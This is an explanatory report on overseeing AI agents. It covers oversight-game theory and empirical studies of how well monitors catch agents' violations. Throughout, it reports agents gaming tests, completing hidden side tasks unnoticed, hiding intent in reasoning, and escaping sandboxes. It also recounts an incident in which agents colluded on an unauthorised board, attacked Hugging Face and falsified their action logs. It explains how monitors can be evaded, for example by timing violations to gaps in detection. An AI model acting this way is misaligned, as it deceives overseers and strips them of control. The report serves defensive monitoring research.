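An overseer is calibrated if, for example, the events they consider 30% likely happen 30% of the time. Emmons and colleagues prove that an overseer who knows the agent's policy and how the world works can stay calibrated even if the agent interferes. To do this, the overseer treats the agent as part of the environment, adds the agent's observations to the hidden state, and updates their beliefs as usual. Interference can make the overseer less certain, but it doesn't bias their beliefs.

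For example, suppose the invoice agent pays all 1,000 invoices it receives, including 100 duplicates, and deletes the log line for every duplicate. A technical fault also deletes the lines for 100 genuine payments. An overseer who knows all this would correctly assign a 50% chance of being a duplicate to each payment whose line is missing and 0% to each payment whose line remains. An overseer who blames the fault for every missing line would wrongly assign 10% to the payments in both groups.

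This proof holds even if the agent doesn't share the overseer's goal, but the overseer must know the agent's policy or at least start with calibrated beliefs about which policy it follows. If the policy changes over time, knowing the original policy and the rule for updating it is enough. The overseer of a language model usually has neither this knowledge nor calibrated beliefs about the policy.

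#### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The overseer sees one quality of every product. The agent sees the other quality, for some or all of the products, and can hide products before the overseer chooses. The agent does best by hiding the products that look worst to it.

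The payoffs in the extreme cases follow from simple averages:

| Products hidden | Agent sees nothing, overseer picks the best visible quality | Agent sees all five, overseer picks the best visible quality | Agent sees all five, overseer picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

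The simulations, with 30,000 trials per setting, showed the same pattern. An agent with no private information should hide no products from the overseer. As it learns more, it should hide more of them, but hiding too many wastes what the overseer knows. If the overseer chooses almost at random, the agent should hide all but one product and in effect make the choice itself.

That last case is troubling for oversight, because an agent that has correctly judged its overseer to be unreliable would behave the same way as one that has merely decided to get its way. Either would show the overseer a list with one product on it.

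### When a request for help goes unheeded

In the games described so far, the agent could ask without penalty. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a game in which interaction carries a penalty. The agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the overseer chooses whether to trust it or intervene. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides to a similar interface. The overseer can intervene only if the agent asks.

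In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound, which the operator can't see from the floor. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance the shelf is about to collapse. For this operator, the grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The robot doesn't know how much the operator cares about safety, and thinks there is a 50% chance they would want a dangerous grab stopped. Asking lowers the payoff by 100.

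Suppose the shelf is about to collapse and the robot asks before grabbing. If the operator treats the request as routine, they still expect 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 from the grab, so they approve it. The robot can predict this approval, and asking would only reduce the payoff, so it goes ahead without asking. The shelf collapses, as the robot knew it would, even though the operator would have wanted to stop the grab.

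Now suppose both players understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is dangerous. A request then proves the danger, and the operator stops the grab. This gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 compared with never asking.

Tong calculates when this kind of avoidable harm occurs. Two conditions must hold:

- The chance that the operator would want a dangerous grab stopped is above 100/840, or about 12%. Otherwise asking isn't worth its cost.
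- The operator's initial estimate of the danger is at most 430/1,270, or about 34%. Above this, they would stop the grab on request even if they learned nothing from being asked.

An operator who starts out more worried is therefore better protected. At an estimate of 40%, the grab has an expected value of −78 to the operator, who would stop it, so the robot would ask.

The remedy works only if the robot doesn't ask when the shelf is sound. If it asked before every grab, the operator would learn nothing from a request, so their estimate would stay at 30% and they would approve. A confirmation box that appears before every action has the same defect. An interface could instead reserve one kind of request for cases where the agent has found a specific danger, and show the overseer how these requests differ from routine ones.

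#### Learning over repeated rounds

If the same situation recurs, the operator can learn from accidents. In the example, the operator can learn from a single dangerous grab. It causes a visible accident 90% of the time, and because this never happens with a sound shelf, an accident shows that the shelf is dangerous. The rest of the time, the grab looks normal and some instability follows. This outcome is twice as likely with a dangerous shelf as with a sound one, so it still raises the operator's estimate that the shelf is dangerous from 30% to 46%.

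Learning is slower when the evidence is weaker. Suppose the operator starts with an estimate of 1%, and a dangerous shelf only raises the rate of visible incidents from 10% to 20%. With the same 34% threshold, Tong's bounds imply that the operator would need an average of between 88 and 104 grabs before intervening.

The robot can speed this up by asking whenever there is danger, even though the operator ignores the first request. If the operator later understands what that request meant, they will act on the next one. Tong shows that asking in this way beats never asking if the probability that the operator is safety-minded exceeds the earlier 12% divided by the discount factor, which measures how much the team values the next round relative to this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 13%. Tong does not determine the best policy over many rounds.

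### When the agent's goals are in doubt

These results assume that the agent and the overseer share the same payoffs, and most also assume that the overseer reasons perfectly. Garber and colleagues warn that even an agreed payoff may leave out things the overseer cares about. The conclusion that a better-informed agent need never ask is especially fragile, because a small difference in goals can reverse it.

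The agent in the File Deletion Game could agree with the overseer about everything except how bad the crash is. If the overseer values running modern code on version 1.0 at −5 and the agent values it at −0.1, the agent still asks about modern code, because it avoids a loss of 0.1 when the overseer refuses on version 1.0. Its behaviour doesn't change, so the overseer still gets +7/4.

Now change the agent's value from −0.1 to +0.1. Running modern code is now good for the agent on either version, so it stops asking. The overseer's payoff falls to (3 − 1 − 5 + 5)/4 = +1/2. (There is also a slightly better equilibrium, in which the agent asks only about legacy code and the overseer gets +3/4.) The overseer would have been better off with a rule that the agent must always ask:

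| Rule | Overseer's payoff if the agent shares the goal | Overseer's payoff if the agent values the crash at +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to ask | +7/4 | +1/2 |
| The agent must always ask | +1 | +1 |
| The agent must always ask and can name the code type | +2 | +2 |

The last row requires honest reports, and here the agent has a reason to give them. If it called modern code "legacy", the overseer would approve the code on 1.0, which is worth 0.1 to the agent, but refuse it on 2.0, where the agent would lose 5. If the agent valued the crash at 6, it would gain by lying, and the overseer could no longer rely on its reports.

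Mandatory approval works in this game because the overseer knows the version. With the original invoice log, the overseer has no useful information to add. If the invoice agent valued paying a duplicate at +0.1, it would pay every invoice, and the overseer would get 0.4 per invoice. Requiring approval would give the same result, since the overseer would approve everything. Reports from the agent wouldn't help, because it would call every invoice genuine. Requiring approval helps only when the overseer gets evidence from elsewhere, such as the supplier's original bill.

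#### What economists found about biased experts

Economists have studied the same choice between taking an expert's advice and letting the expert decide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed an expert whose interests differ from those of the person they advise. In equilibrium, the expert reports only a range that contains the truth. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that letting the expert decide is better than asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is small compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes things worse unless the conflict is extreme.

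Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014) show in *Accept or Reject?* that when the only options are to approve or refuse an action, following a slightly biased expert's advice gives the same result as letting the expert decide. Suppose four projects in ten are good, a good one earns 1 and a bad one loses 1. In their simplest model, an unbiased expert's advice is worth 0.16 per project. If the expert gets a bonus of 1 for every good project accepted, the advice is worth 0.13. At a bonus of 5, it is worth nothing. Above that, the decision-maker should ignore the advice and reject every project, and letting the expert decide would lose money.

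If the decision-maker also has private information, it is better for them to ask for advice and make the final decision themselves than to delegate it. This supports requiring an agent to get its overseer's approval when the overseer knows something the agent doesn't, as in the File Deletion Game.

#### Limiting what to delegate

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when someone should delegate to an AI system without being sure of its goals or beliefs. They prove that delegating every possible decision makes sense only if the system shares every preference between actions that the person would have after learning exactly what the system believes and values.

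Delegation can make sense despite more disagreement when it covers only a limited set of decisions. In one example, a system's rain forecasts are too cautious. When it gives a 60% chance, rain is certain, and when it gives 40%, there is no rain. A person who has no forecast should let the system decide whether to accept bets on rain, because its choices are never worse than theirs. Someone who knew about its caution would still sometimes disagree with it, for instance when it gives a 60% chance and turns down a bet worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 90%.

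The overseer could let the invoice agent pay small bills from established suppliers on its own and require approval for the rest, but would still need evidence about how the agent behaves on small bills. Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable system can change which decisions arise, so the overseer should also consider whether delegation creates new opportunities for harm, and what they are.

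#### Making the agent ask regardless

A designer could also try to build an agent that always asks before acting, regardless of what it and its overseer each know. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent with separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weight on deferring is so large that no gain on the task makes up for acting without approval. Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits for approval, even in games like those of Garber and colleagues.

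In the File Deletion Game without messages, this rule lowers the payoff from +7/4 to +1 if the agent shares the overseer's goal, but it protects against an agent that doesn't. If the agent can truthfully name the code type, the payoff is +2 and the rule doesn't lower it.

The proof covers an agent that actually maximises these scores. Nayebi extends it to agents that learn the scores approximately, with a bounded probability of failure. But Nayebi also proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent that someone has tampered with, whether it will ever stop deferring.

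An agent that always defers can still do harm on average. Nayebi's guarantee of a non-negative expected benefit holds only if stopping is itself safe on average and the overseer refuses whenever their information suggests that the action is worse than stopping. Even then, the overseer can refuse only based on what they know. If the invoice agent requests approval for each payment but includes only the amount, a careful overseer will approve the duplicates along with everything else.

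## Measuring how monitors of language-model agents depend on what they are shown

The monitor of a language-model agent is usually another language model. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, one frontier AI agent typically reviews another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text in which it plans those actions before taking them. Theorems can establish what an ideal reader could conclude from what it is shown, but nobody can calculate how much a language model will conclude from the same material, so developers have to measure it.

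AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In practice, any measurement of monitorability depends on the agent, the monitor and what the monitor is shown. To measure the effect of what the monitor is shown, the experimenter has to keep the agent and the monitor the same.

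### How to run the comparison

For the invoice agent, the test could go like this:

1. Collect some runs in which the agent pays a duplicate and some in which it doesn't, and have someone check which is which.
2. Make several versions of the record of each run, each with a different view.
3. Give every version to the same monitor with the same instructions, and ask for a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
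4. For each view separately, set the alarm threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of clean runs, such as 5%.
5. Compare the shares of violations that the monitor flags at those thresholds.

The views might be:

| View | What the monitor gets |
|---|---|
| Final output | The agent's summary of its day, such as "12 invoices processed" |
| Actions | Every tool call, such as opening an old payment record or paying a bill |
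| Actions with reasoning text | The tool calls and what the agent wrote before each one |
| Actions with environment facts | The tool calls and the company's payment records, copied directly from its database |

Reasoning text and payment records can both reveal a duplicate, but the agent writes the reasoning text itself.

Step 4 is needed because showing the monitor more information can shift all its scores. Suppose the monitor flags every run that scores above 0.5. When it sees only actions, it flags 40% of violations and 5% of clean runs. When it also sees reasoning text, it flags 70% of violations and 30% of clean runs. The text may have helped it distinguish violations from clean runs, or may only have raised its scores for all runs. To find out, the experimenter raises the threshold until the monitor flags 5% of clean runs again. If it still flags 60% of violations, the text helped,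 but if it flags 40%, the same as with actions alone, the text made no difference.

Some researchers combine both error rates into one number. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of violations flagged) and specificity (the share of clean runs not flagged) for some of its tests. A monitor that flags everything scores zero on this measure. But monitors with equal scores can differ widely in how many false alarms they raise. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.90, and so does one with 82% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If one run in a thousand contains a violation, the first raises about 111 false alarms for every violation it catches, and the second raises about 12.

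### What reasoning text adds

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor can be far more effective when it reads an agent's reasoning than when it sees only the agent's actions and outputs. The agent was OpenAI's o3-mini, which sometimes gamed the tests in coding tasks instead of solving the problem. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini.

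OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a broader set of tests, of three types:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change the agent's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether its behaviour changes. The monitor then has to tell from the reasoning whether the hint had an influence.
- **Process:** the agent solves a problem that has only a few possible solution paths. The monitor has to find the necessary steps in the reasoning.
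- **Outcome-property:** the monitor has to predict a property of the agent's final response from its reasoning, such as whether it will be harmful.

OpenAI has released datasets and code for many of these tests, so that other developers can report results for their own models.

Intervention tests need a correction because an agent that gets a hint might have solved the problem without it. If the agent solves 40% of problems without the hint and 90% with it, at least 50 of every 90 correct answers, or 56%, are due to the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of correct answers that the monitor attributes to the hint by this minimum, and caps the result at 1. A monitor that attributes 50% of them to the hint scores 0.5/0.56, or about 0.9. However, a monitor that attributes every correct answer to the hint scores 1, so the experimenter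 should also report a false-alarm rate.

#### METR's test with side tasks

In January 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a test on complete agent runs. Each agent got a main task and a side task, and had to finish the side task without alerting the monitor, which was told only about the main task. The six main tasks included looking up an election result and finishing a machine-learning exercise. The nine side tasks included copying a line of text into a file and installing software with a known security flaw. METR set the threshold for each pairing of agent and monitor so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs.

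Among the runs in which GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, completed the side task, the monitors caught an average of 52% when they couldn't see its reasoning and 80% when they could. METR's summary gives a gain of over 50 percentage points, but these rates differ by 28. Seeing the reasoning made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR suggests two possible reasons: the monitors saw only summaries of that model's reasoning, and they already caught it very often without the summaries.

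More capable monitors caught more side tasks, and more capable agents completed more of them unnoticed. METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, roughly how long a person would need for the hardest tasks it can complete. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the agent's chance of escaping notice rose with its time horizon relative to the monitor's.

As a monitor, GPT-5 caught nearly every side task that took several conspicuous steps. It missed most of those that left only one small visible action in the log, and METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could be expected to recognise them. Monitors also failed when the log contained good evidence. GPT-4o detected that an agent had run a program that searches a computer for security flaws, but classified this as probably part of the main task, so a fuller log wouldn't have helped.

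METR describes these results as early. The task set is small, and nobody had trained the agents to hide side tasks or put much effort into the monitors' instructions. The agents often behaved very suspiciously, so the catch rate might be much lower than 52% for a more careful agent.

### When more information makes a monitor worse

A monitor that sees everything can do worse than one that sees less. Researchers have tested this on three collections of tasks in which an agent pursues a harmful goal alongside its assigned work: SHADE-Arena (long personal-assistance tasks), MLE-Sabotage (machine-learning engineering), and BigCodeBench-Sabotage (short programming problems). The monitors read the agent's actions alone, its reasoning alone, both in full, or selected excerpts.

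The researchers tested eight combinations of a monitor model and a task collection. Monitors that read the agent's full reasoning and actions did best in only one combination. Monitors that read only the actions never did best, and did worst in five. The reasoning therefore contained useful evidence, as in METR's test, but the monitors often used it badly when they saw all of it.

The transcripts suggest why. Agents often wrote openly about the harmful goal, sometimes quoting it word for word. This led the monitor to treat the goal as the user's request, even though the user's actual instructions were in the same transcript.

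More text can also make the evidence harder to find. On subtle sabotage tasks, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet 61.7% of the time when the model's extended reasoning was off. It caught the model 20.0% of the time when extended reasoning was on and the transcripts were about ten times longer. With extended reasoning off, the researchers counted the explanations the model wrote between actions as its reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), however, cites an earlier finding that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. The difference may come from how well the monitor filters what it reads. In the sabotage tests, models with extended reasoning were easier to catch when the researchers used the best monitoring method for each model.

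#### Extracting the facts before judging

The excerpts came from a method called extract-and-evaluate:

1. An extractor reads all the actions and reasoning, considers how suspicious they are, and copies out passages that support its view.
2. A judge, which sees only those passages and a description of the agent's main task, gives a suspicion score.

On BigCodeBench-Sabotage, with the small model GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, this caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best method at a 1% false-alarm rate, across five agents with extended reasoning. Using the larger GPT-4.1 as the judge increased the gain to 31.5 points and added little cost, because the judge reads so little. The other methods still used the smaller model, so some of the extra gain comes from the better judge.

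The method worked less well in SHADE-Arena, where the extractor often classified the harmful goal as harmless and left out the most suspicious passages. The judge can't correct this mistake because it never receives the full record. Reading everything was best in only one combination, where the monitor was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the more capable of the two models compared. Smaller monitors generally benefited more from filtering. The researchers don't yet recommend the method for practical use.

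#### Long runs

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied how the length of a run affects monitoring. Their agent had to work out from a user's emails how much she owed her friends and then pay them. The researchers lengthened the runs by inserting unrelated email and file searches. They also added violations, such as paying the wrong person or spending money reserved for another purpose, and paired each run containing a violation with a clean run that was otherwise identical. Seven Claude models served as monitors and scored the runs from 1 to 5.

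The main measure was the average score of runs with violations minus that of clean runs. In runs longer than 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), ordinary monitors gave clean runs higher scores than runs with violations. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was close to zero in runs longer than 50,000 tokens.

Yang and colleagues' remedy also separates reading from judging. One model lists the relevant facts in a ledger, and another judges the ledger. With this method, the difference stayed above 1.5 points for most types of violation, even in the longest runs.

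It also reduced refusals. When payments resembled money laundering, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to give a score in 80–100% of runs because it mistook the question for a request to help with the crime. The model didn't refuse to list the payments, but a neutral list sometimes made the pattern look harmless to the judge.

Some of the improvement may come from differences in the instructions. The model that wrote the ledger had separate instructions for each type of violation, while the ordinary monitor was told only to look for suspicious behaviour, and that actions without explicit authorisation weren't suspicious. Roughly half the text in most of the long runs was inserted material, so monitors might do better or worse on real runs of the same length. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex checks.

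For the invoice agent, the ledger would list the supplier, invoice number, amount and date of each payment. The judge could then be an ordinary program, since finding a repeated invoice number doesn't require a language model.

#### Why this fits the theorem on the value of information

The extractor chooses its excerpts using only the full record, so they are a garbling of it. By the theorem described earlier, an ideal monitor would do at least as well with the full record as with the excerpts.

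Anything in a language model's input can affect the score it gives, and unlike an ideal reasoner, it can't reliably disregard a misleading passage. When a monitor does better with excerpts than with the full transcript, the cause is a weakness in how it handles the extra text.

A low detection rate from the full record therefore doesn't show that the log lacks the necessary facts. Trying a ledger or a stronger monitor on the existing log makes sense before paying for new sensors. If neither helps, the two-copy search described earlier can determine whether the log contains those facts, provided someone can model the system.

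### When an agent must write its reasoning down

Reasoning text can contain a fact that the action log lacks. If the invoice agent writes "same bill as the one we paid in March" and then pays, the overseer learns that the payment was a duplicate. It is less clear what the overseer can infer when the agent doesn't mention an earlier payment.

According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), detecting dangerous actions from reasoning text requires that, whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the incriminating part appears in the text in a form the monitor can read. If the model can work out what to do without writing, the text may contain nothing incriminating.

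Suppose an agent pays every invoice, including the one in ten that are duplicates. An older model has to write out its comparison of two bills, and it mentions the match for 80% of duplicates. A payment without such a remark is then a duplicate with probability

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

A newer model compares the bills without writing anything and mentions the match for only 10% of duplicates. The probability that a bill is a duplicate when the model doesn't mention a match rises to 0.09/0.99, or 9.1%, close to the base rate of 10%. A remark that a bill is a duplicate is just as incriminating as before, but the lack of a remark is now very weak evidence that the bill isn't one. An overseer who still relies on the older model's figures would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

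#### Newer models need to write less

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. The researchers conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures.

Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best previously tested model reached about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and results on mathematics problems may not generalize to other tasks. Still, comparing two invoices is much easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so there is little reason to expect such a model to write the comparison down.

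OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better after pretraining can do more without written reasoning, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning text contains. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

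How much controllability matters is uncertain. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability with monitorability in 12 models, using six of OpenAI's tests, and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the test. The UK institute found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't measure how often models do this without being told.

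#### Innocent-looking text and suspected tests

Training can make a model's reasoning text look innocent without improving its behaviour, an example of the problem in the earlier section on training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised "bad thoughts" in a model's reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued but the model hid its intent. A developer who wants to use reasoning text as evidence should therefore avoid rewarding or penalising the model for what it writes there.

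An agent may also write differently if it knows that a monitor is reading. SHADE-Arena told some agents that their scratchpad was private, but showed it to the monitor anyway. Monitors that read the reasoning caught these agents much more often than they caught agents that knew everything was being monitored. What the agents were told made almost no difference for monitors that saw only the actions. The same Chinese report mentions a similar result from OpenAI, whose agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told about a monitor.

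The theorem on the value of information doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that observing something doesn't change it. Experimenters should also tell the agent the same thing in every condition when they compare views. Otherwise they can't know whether a change in detection comes from the monitor's view or from the agent's response to it.

Models increasingly suspect they are being tested, even when nobody tells them. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Considering the possibility doesn't necessarily change what a model does. But if a model behaves or writes more carefully when it suspects a test, the detection rate from that test may not apply to ordinary work. Researchers could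 check this by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test.

### What an actions-only monitor misses

The UK institute also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. 凤凰网 gives these results for the least protected sandbox:

| Model | Attempts that escaped without an alarm |
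|---|---|
| Previously tested models | under 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release, safeguards off | 45% |
| "DERWENT", a newer model from an undisclosed developer | 32% |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of its runs in this one. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) describes the same pattern more generally, saying that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor.

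An attempt counts only if the model escapes and the monitor doesn't flag it, so the percentages also depend on how well the model can escape. Some of the increase from under 15% to 45% could therefore come from better escape skills. To isolate the monitor's performance, one would need the share of successful escapes that it missed, which is how METR calculated its 52% and 80%.

The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. The institute concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

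All such figures also depend on the test cases. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated the attacks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

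#### What the reasoning text showed

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, much of it explicit. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and wrote about why they joined. They mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation scored them, and they were inclined to help the other agents. A monitor that read this reasoning at the time could have found strong evidence of what was happening.

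The record of actions was less reliable. In at least 20% of the transcripts, agents expressed interest in tampering with that record, and about 7% contained tool calls that the agents had successfully falsified. When agents gave a reason, they said they wanted to mislead the automated scorer, not people. They showed little interest in changing their reasoning text, perhaps because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

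In these places the log of actions was false and the reasoning text was the better evidence, though it would be natural to trust the log over the agent's own account. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but METR couldn't rule out having missed larger ones. A log that the agent can alter also undermines every method that relies on a known observation function, because the relation between the trace and the run is no longer known.

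#### What monitors saw and missed

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their sandbox. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that OpenAI traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation went ahead.

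The June alert would count as a success in a test of monitors, because it came before the attack and pointed to real unauthorised activity. But nobody stopped the evaluation in response, so the alert prevented nothing. A detection rate measures only how often the monitor raises the alarm, so a company also needs to decide in advance who will respond and what they will shut down.

OpenAI states in its technical report that its production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe. The report also lists more monitoring of reasoning text among the planned changes. METR's investigation didn't cover safeguards, so it doesn't confirm the claim about guardrails or show what OpenAI's monitors could see during the attack. Even if the claim is correct, production guardrails protect a research environment only if it is connected to them.

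Reading everything afterwards was also difficult because there was so much text. METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days. An automated search found 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls, but investigators came across several others it had missed. The model doing the search had access to both the actions and the original reasoning, and had been told what to look for. METR thinks it missed the others mostly because the falsification was complex and took place in background processes that were hard to follow.

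A monitor that reads one transcript at a time can also miss the scale of a joint effort. One agent's transcript may show it reading and answering a message, but investigators needed the message board and over a thousand transcripts to establish that hundreds of agents were working together. Similarly, if a supplier sends the same bill to fifty branches of a company and a separate agent pays it at each branch, each agent's log shows a single ordinary payment. The forty-nine duplicates are visible only when someone combines the logs.

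## Observability guarantees to require, and how to check them

People who buy, build or audit monitors need requirements that a real system can pass or fail. The table lists seven, each with a test that could reveal a failure. In the formulas, e is the violation, D is the longest acceptable delay, p is the lowest acceptable detection probability, and h is everything the agent knows when it acts, including how and when it has chosen to act.

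| Requirement | Formal statement | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within a stated delay | G(e → X^D K P e) | Search the model for a violating run and a clean run with the same trace | The search finds such a pair |
| A detection probability for every policy | Pr(alarm within D steps, given e and h) ≥ p, for every h | Plant violations on every route and at every time of the week | The misses cluster in one place |
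| Coverage | Every action that could break the rule leaves an entry that reaches the monitor | Compare the monitor's list of payments with the bank's | The bank made a payment that the monitor never received |
| Records the agent can't alter | Whatever the agent does, later traces begin with the earlier trace, unchanged | Give testers the agent's permissions and ask them to change an entry | Entry numbers are missing, or two copies differ |
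| A channel independent of the agent | Given what really happened, the entry has the same probabilities under every policy | Find out who writes each field | All the evidence comes from the agent's own text |
| An alarm when assumptions break | If no run in the model fits the trace, the verdict is "assumptions contradicted" | Disconnect a feed, or enter a trace that the model forbids | The verdict stays "satisfied" |
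| A safe default | An action goes ahead only if the rules permit it in every run that fits the trace; otherwise a chosen fallback applies | Switch the monitor off | Payments keep going out |

The formula for detection within a delay is Bollig's condition for diagnosability. The delay should also include the time it takes to stop the harm. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI incident report about an agent that reached an external chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours before it was killed. That response would meet a 20-minute deadline for detection but miss a one-hour deadline for stopping the agent.

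### A bank feed that is sometimes wrong

Bollig's condition requires certainty, which a sensor that makes mistakes can't usually provide. Suppose the bank compares each of the invoice agent's payments with earlier ones and sends the overseer a flag when a payment looks like a duplicate. This feed flags 95% of duplicate payments and 1% of valid ones. If the agent pays all of 1,000 invoices, the average result is:

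| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 95 | 5 |
| Genuine invoices | 9 | 891 |

The probability that an unflagged payment is a duplicate is then 5/896, or 0.56%. If the agent pays only duplicates, it is 100%, as with the flagging program discussed earlier.

The overseer can get a better guarantee by bounding the share of all *invoices* that become unflagged duplicate payments. If the agent pays a fraction *a* of the duplicates, this share is 0.1 × *a* × 0.05, which is at most 0.5% however the agent treats genuine invoices. By holding genuine invoices, the agent can make duplicates a larger share of its unflagged payments, but it can't get more duplicates past the feed.

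This calculation assumes that the agent can't foresee the flags. The results change if it can:

| The agent's position | Unflagged duplicates, as a share of invoices | Share of duplicate payments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| It can't foresee the flags | at most 0.5% | 95% |
| It knows which duplicates the feed will miss | at most 0.5% | as low as 0% |
| It can also move payments to where the feed doesn't look | up to 10% | as low as 0% |

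Knowing in advance which duplicates the feed will miss doesn't by itself let the agent break the 0.5% limit. The feed would miss only five of 100 duplicates, so the agent can pay those five and hold the rest. But the overseer then never sees a flag on a duplicate, even though the feed's specification still gives its detection rate as 95%.

The limit fails if the agent can also influence whether the feed misses a payment. Suppose the feed never makes a mistake while running but is offline for about eight hours a week, or 5% of the time. It would catch 95% of duplicates paid at random times. An agent that knows the schedule can save up its duplicates and pay them all while the feed is offline. Up to 10% of invoices then become unflagged duplicate payments, 20 times the limit.

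#### What the agent knows when it acts

A detection probability therefore has to hold given everything the agent knows when it acts, which is why h appears in the table. If the detection probability is at least p in every situation h, every policy has an overall detection rate of at least p, because that rate is a weighted average over those situations. If the probability is below p in some situation the agent can reach, a policy that breaks the rule only there has a detection rate below p.

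A feed that has a 95% chance of catching each violation can still miss all of them. Suppose the feed has a 5% chance of being broken for the whole month and otherwise catches everything, and the agent can't find out whether it is broken. Each duplicate payment has a 95% chance of being caught, but there is a 5% chance that all 20 duplicates in a month escape. If the misses were independent, that chance would be less than one in 10²⁵. The designer should therefore ask what could disable detection for many violations at once.

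To test the feed, the company can plant duplicate payments to an account it owns. If the feed flags 59 out of 59, the company can be 95% confident that the detection rate is at least 95%, because a feed with a lower rate would pass less than 5% of the time. The test is strict, since even a feed with a true rate of 99% fails it 45% of the time. The company should run it separately for each payment method and for any period when the feed might behave differently, because a pooled test could hide a gap in one of them.

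### Random audits

An audit is also an imperfect sensor. If a clerk checks a random 5% of payments and the agent makes 20 duplicate payments, the chance that the clerk checks none of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

| Share of payments audited | Chance that all 20 violations escape | Violations needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
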